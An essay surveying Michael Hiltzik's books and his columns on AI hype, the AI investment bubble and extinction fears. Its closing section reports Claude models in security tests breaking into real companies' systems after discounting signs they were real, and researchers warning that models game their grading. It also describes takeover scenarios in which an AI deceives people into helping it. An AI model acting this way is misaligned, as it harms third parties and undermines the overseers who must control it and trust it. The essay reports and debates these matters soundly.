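*Colossus* (2010) is a history of Hoover Dam, which Hiltzik's website calls one of America's "most awe-inspiring, if dubious, achievements". Hiltzik gives Frank Crowe, the construction boss, much of the credit for building it, and shows how Crowe drove his men beyond endurance until they went on strike.

*The New Deal* followed in 2011. Hiltzik explains Franklin Roosevelt's programme largely through the president's ability to hold together advisers who disagreed about nearly everything, from the fiscal conservative Lewis Douglas to the radical Rexford Tugwell. He thinks the self-confidence behind that ability later led Roosevelt into the misjudgments that ended the programme.

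In *Iron Empires* (2020), Hiltzik turned to private builders Cornelius Vanderbilt, Jay Gould, J. P. Morgan and E. H. Harriman, who made a national rail network out of what he called "a patchwork of short lines" (quoted by Kirkus Reviews). Their fights for control also set off market panics and strikes. The critics whose reviews Book Marks collected enjoyed the characters, but one found no new interpretation and another objected that Hiltzik treats the network as "a self-evident good".

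Ackerman (2020), who has written about Gould's gold speculation, called *Iron Empires* "a grand story well told" in a review but judged the railroad barons more harshly. In his view, they enriched themselves at the public's expense, laid thousands of miles of redundant track, and benefited society only occasionally. A historian who looks mainly at the finished network can easily forget what the country wasted in building it.

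### The fight over private accounts

Hiltzik wrote *The Plot Against Social Security* (2005) to stop President George W. Bush's plan to add personal accounts to Social Security. Workers could have put part of their payroll tax into these accounts, to be invested in shares and bonds, in exchange for a smaller guaranteed pension. Supporters said that the baby boomers' retirement would bankrupt the existing system, that the $1.7 trillion of government bonds in its trust fund was worthless paper, and that workers would earn more by investing for themselves.

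Hiltzik calls all of these claims myths. His case is strong on bankruptcy, because workers keep paying the tax, so the system could fail to cover all promised benefits but would still have money to pay out. His case on the trust fund is less clear-cut, because its bonds are a real obligation of the government, but the government still has to tax or borrow to repay them.

The supporters' best argument for private accounts was that shares have usually earned more over a working life than Social Security pays on contributions. Workers could also have left their accounts to their children. But payroll taxes pay for current pensions, so the government would have had to replace the money that went into the accounts, and workers would have carried the risk of a bad market.

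Hiltzik also documented the privatisation lobby's links to brokerage and insurance companies that stood to profit. These links were a good reason to check the lobby's figures, though they did not make the figures wrong. He also proposed repairs to the parts of the system he thought needed them. Congress never adopted Bush's plan.

### Kenya and California

*A Death in Kenya* (1991), which came out of Hiltzik's Nairobi posting, follows the case of Julie Ward, a British visitor who died in a game reserve in 1988. Officials insisted that wild animals had killed her, although a post-mortem had found that she was murdered. Her father, John Ward, spent $396,000 investigating and exposed forgery and a government cover-up. Hiltzik sympathised with him but doubted his ability as a detective. The book appeared before two rangers stood trial for the murder and were acquitted.

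His most recent book, *Golden State* (2025), covers California from the first European contact in 1542 to the present. *In 'Golden State,' Michael Hiltzik examines California's history and influence* is Larsen's interview with him for the Orange County Register. Asked how he came to the subject, Hiltzik said his books on PARC, Hoover Dam and Lawrence had all been about California in some way. He had pitched this one as a look at what the state had taught the rest of the world, and he acknowledged that some of the lessons were bad. Readers were most surprised by Earl Warren's 1942 testimony to Congress about Japanese Americans, which Hiltzik called "really vile." Warren later became a liberal chief justice of the United States.

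Hiltzik is hard on California's villains but does not accept every charge against them. The film *Chinatown* portrayed the scheme to bring Owens Valley water to Los Angeles as pure corruption. Hiltzik writes that the aqueduct did make rich men richer, but that greed was not the only reason for building it. Chris Vognar praised this passage in the Los Angeles Times' *California's big, storied past gets a nuanced, superbly researched retelling* (2025). He also noted that some subjects get little space, including the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which Hiltzik covers within a chapter on the Watts uprising of 1965. Vognar is a freelancer, but his review ran in the newspaper where Hiltzik is a columnist.

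Starkey, a Californian who grew up in Sacramento, had no such connection. In his review, *Golden State*, he found the book "pretty gloomy stuff overall". After so many chapters of massacre, swindling and racism, he was surprised to reach an epilogue called "Keeping the California Dream Alive".

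## Technology and artificial intelligence in Hiltzik's column

Hiltzik was a business reporter in Los Angeles during the internet stock boom of the late 1990s, and he often brings it up when he writes about artificial intelligence. He also compares AI with cryptocurrency, driverless cars, and the metaverse, the virtual world that led Facebook to rename itself Meta in 2021. In his view, the promoters of all these technologies promised the public a future they could not yet deliver.

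Since 2022 Hiltzik has argued that people exaggerate what AI can do, that investors have overpaid for the companies that make it, and that it is not about to kill everyone. He could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, the internet changed the world after 1999, but many people who had bought shares in internet companies lost their money.

### Hype and how to resist it

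In *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, published in October 2022, Hiltzik asked experts what they thought of Optimus, a humanoid robot that Elon Musk had shown to an audience of engineers on 30 September. The robot walked gingerly, waved its arms and held a watering can over some plant boxes. Musk promised "a future where there is no poverty". Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland called the event "quite the dud", partly because Musk had not explained what the robot was for.

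Much of the column draws on a checklist that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan posted online on the day of the demonstration. It lists 18 pitfalls in reporting on AI, such as illustrating articles with humanoid robots, using words like "learning" and "seeing" for what software does, and quoting mainly the people who built the tool. Hiltzik admitted his own column had a robot picture. Kapoor told him that nobody says "the truck is driving on the road", yet people say AI is grading homework. He thought some researchers hid the human work behind their systems because a breakthrough attracts investors, much as the word "dot-com" did around 2000.

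The column's best example is essay grading. A study had reported that software and human graders gave similar marks, and newspapers told professors they could take a break. Les Perelman of MIT then built a program that wrote gibberish essays and showed that grading software could not distinguish them from sensible ones. More generally, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Hiltzik that something can take the form of a legal document or a computer program without being a valid one. He ended the column with her advice to "resist the urge to be impressed".

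That is good advice for anyone reading a press release. But it doesn't cover what evidence should change a reader's mind, which became a problem as AI systems improved.

Hiltzik wrote about hype again in July 2023, by which time it had shifted from robots to chatbots, and in January 2026. The later column, *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, is about Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and once directed MIT's AI laboratory. In 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to mark them every year until he was 95. He predicted that no robot able to help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would appear before 2028. In 2026 he reported that none was in sight. Overall, he found that he had been "a little too optimistic".

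Hiltzik cited Brooks to argue that progress towards driverless cars had stalled. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stranded many of Waymo's robotaxis. The cars sometimes send staff a request for confirmation when traffic lights are out, and the requests piled up. Waymo told Hiltzik that its staff only choose between routes the car suggests and cannot drive it remotely, so the dispute is partly about whether advice counts as driving. Hiltzik's own standard was a car that can go anywhere in any conditions without human help. He was right that nobody sells one, but a passenger who wants a taxi across San Francisco doesn't need a car that meets that standard.

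Brooks also explained that chatbots make things up because their large language models learn which word is likely to come next. The models therefore produce "something that sounds like an answer", whether or not it is true. He expected more progress from confining the models to particular jobs than from training them on more data.

In March 2025, Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of Hiltzik's newspaper, introduced "Insights" on its opinion pages. These AI-generated labels rate the politics of an article and list opposing views. Techdirt's *The LA Times' Political Rating "AI" Is A Silly Joke*, a hostile account of the launch, describes how editors had to delete one from a column about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, and how another, containing a defense of AI, appeared under a column about the dangers of leaving AI unregulated. Soon-Shiong said the feature would appear on "some Voices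 content", using the paper's label for opinion. Hiltzik writes opinion columns, but none of Techdirt's examples was his.

### The AI bubble

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, Hiltzik called the model a bust and began to predict a crash. The industry had relied on scaling, or improving models by adding computing power and data, and he took the disappointment as a sign that this approach had failed. He also treated *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outstrips humans, as close to parody.

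Mathematical results from 2026 count against the technical half of this argument. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check and very unlikely to have come from brute force. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

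These results are also relevant to the warnings Bender and Brooks had given Hiltzik's readers. Graders can be fooled by a gibberish essay and readers by a made-up fact, but text that only sounds like a proof fails when mathematicians check it. AI had not hit a wall in 2025, though Hiltzik may still be right about scaling in a narrower sense, because no one can tell from a proof how much of the model's ability came from computing power and how much from better training methods.

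The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has moved further from Hiltzik's position. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast comes from the same people and is based mainly on their estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so it can't confirm the first one, though it is now harder to dismiss.

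The financial half of Hiltzik's argument is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the technology failing. Xerox's experience in *Dealers of Lightning* shows that an invention can succeed without enriching the company that paid for it. In *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble* (June 2026), Hiltzik argued against buying AI shares. Anthropic had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and OpenAI was considering one. Private investors valued them at $965 billion and about $852 billion, although neither had reported a profitable quarter. According to figures published by the blogger Ed Zitron and the Financial Times, OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. Hiltzik asked OpenAI whether this was accurate and got no reply.

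He also collected evidence that customers were unhappy. In one survey, more than half the firms that had replaced workers with AI admitted the firings were a mistake. Uber's chief operating officer said the company had not seen productivity gains to match its spending. Another Uber executive said it had used up its whole 2026 budget for Anthropic's Claude by mid-March. Hiltzik presented this as a story about cost, but it also shows demand, since Uber's staff must have been using Claude far more than their managers expected. His figures on data centers are also ambiguous. Almost half of those planned in the United States for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, but often because of local opposition or shortages of power and equipment, which would not prove a lack of demand.

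He cited the precedent of 1999, when more than 480 American companies went public. According to Hiltzik, about half were bankrupt by 2001 and another 20% were eventually bought for less than their IPO price. He doesn't say where the bankruptcy figure comes from. Even a much lower figure would be a warning to anyone buying shares in unprofitable companies, and three-quarters of that year's internet companies lost money.

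Hiltzik also suggested that the rush to sell shares meant insiders could sense the end of the boom. He wrote that an IPO is typically a way for founders and early investors to cash out at a time of their choosing. He quoted Benjamin Graham, Warren Buffett's mentor, who warned in 1949 that companies issue new shares when conditions favor the seller. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, Bareis (2026) makes the related point that somebody always profits from hype, even when it fades. Bareis also cites Hiltzik's 2025 column as an example of the view that the bubble was about to burst.

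But sellers choose the time of almost every IPO, including the ones that made their buyers rich, so the timing doesn't help distinguish a bubble from a healthy boom. A simpler explanation, found in Hiltzik's own column, is that these companies need enormous amounts of money and selling shares is one way to get it. SpaceX, which had promoted itself partly as an AI company, raised $85 billion in its IPO that June and was borrowing $20 billion more within days.

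In November 2026 the Bank of England expressed a similar worry more cautiously. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected. It described how much damage a disappointment could do but, unlike Hiltzik, did not predict one.

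By early October 2026, the IPOs had not yet tested his argument. Anthropic had not yet gone public, though its prospectus had leaked. Hiltzik's June claim that the bubble was "deflating in front of our eyes" was premature at best, since borrowing for AI was still growing five months later.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, agreed with him, writing in a post, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). A leaked prospectus followed, in which Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning was weaker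 evidence of belief than the researchers' posts.

Hiltzik answered in October with *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*. He wrote that Coxon had left Anthropic "after a few months of employment", and mentioned only in passing that he had also worked at OpenAI, where Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was just as dismissive of the extinction scenario but fairer to Coxon. Coxon's experience put him in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, though it doesn't establish whether they were right.

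Hiltzik's main source was Michael Vermeer, who studies the risks of new technologies at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer said that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on assumptions nobody can test. The estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said anyone offering such a number was "just making a wild guess". Shendruk criticized the false precision of Hubinger's estimate but mistakenly changed its deadline from the next decade to 2030.

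People still have to make decisions about dangers that have never occurred. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that researchers can study the mechanisms and test parts of a predicted scenario even without past cases to count. A forecaster should state the assumptions and say what would change the forecast. Hiltzik doesn't do this for his own forecast, "No, AI is not poised to extinguish humankind," which also depends on guesses about systems nobody has built yet.

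Hiltzik says Vermeer's team acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought "they probably should be". Vermeer described the work differently in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team set out to show that no scenario was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They decided that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat and concluded that a determined effort to heat the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases could leave humans nowhere to live. Vermeer thought all this would be extremely difficult, but wrote that it was "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

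Hiltzik is right that the routes RAND studied require human action. According to Vermeer's essay, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after humans were gone. But people offer little protection if they have been deceived into helping. Vermeer also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, "perhaps even unintentionally".

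The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objected that the study had addressed the wrong question. Conquerors rarely kill everybody. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time. The Observatory does not show that an AI could take control, but its argument makes the difficulty of killing eight billion people at once much less reassuring.

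Hiltzik also cited a series of break-ins during the summer, when AI systems undergoing security tests got into real companies' computers. He blamed the people in charge, writing that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to see what would happen and that managers in other cases seemed to have left the systems running unattended. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI case, which he thought pointed to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", all of it avoidable.

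Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, supports part of this. It covers four break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation, although a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything. The configuration error made the break-ins possible, but a better-behaved model would have stopped. Hiltzik insists that such systems are "still under their handlers' control", though in the same sentence he complains that the handlers had not been paying attention.

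Hiltzik thinks the language people use has made the panic worse. He quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who objects to stories about "rogue agents" that escape, scheme and collude. He traces this anthropomorphism, the habit of describing machines as if they had human thoughts or intentions, back to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose users believed it had feelings even when they knew it was a program. He and Mitchell are right that "rogue" suggests a motive nobody has demonstrated, but software that breaks into a company does the same damage with or without a motive.

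Hiltzik also claims that "nothing AI does happens entirely on its own", and turns to an example from mathematics. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. A mathematician who had been working on the problem, and whose team may have used an OpenAI system, essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied this, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the team's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute is over credit, though Hiltzik presents it as a challenge to OpenAI's claim to have solved the problem. The proof is correct whoever had the ideas first, and human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas.

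Hiltzik also describes a similar dispute over an enzyme system that Anthropic said Claude had discovered. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, said his team had found the pattern first and revealed it to Claude while using the model. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work and had not trained Claude on users' conversations. If Rodríguez Mestre is right, Anthropic owes his team credit. Neither dispute has much bearing on whether people can control these systems.

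Hiltzik concludes that "it's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about". Most people who fear AI would agree that humans are part of the problem. Axios lists pressure from investors and competition with China among the reasons companies keep building AI quickly. In *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, Sumner (2026) accepts that the industry's leaders may be liars but argues that their products could still cause a worldwide disaster. The risk may be high if safety depends on careless people becoming careful.

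Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, gave a more specific reason for concern at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His estimate is as much a judgment as Hubinger's, but researchers can already study the problem he described. Hiltzik's column, published a month earlier, does not address it.

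Hiltzik would rather readers worried about the harm AI is already doing, such as lost jobs and environmental damage from data centers, than about extinction, which is less certain. Marcus also thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Vermeer doesn't think people have to choose between the two concerns. In his essay, he opposed shutting AI development down but argued that even readers who don't believe in the extinction risk should support safety research, because the same precautions would reduce the smaller harms.
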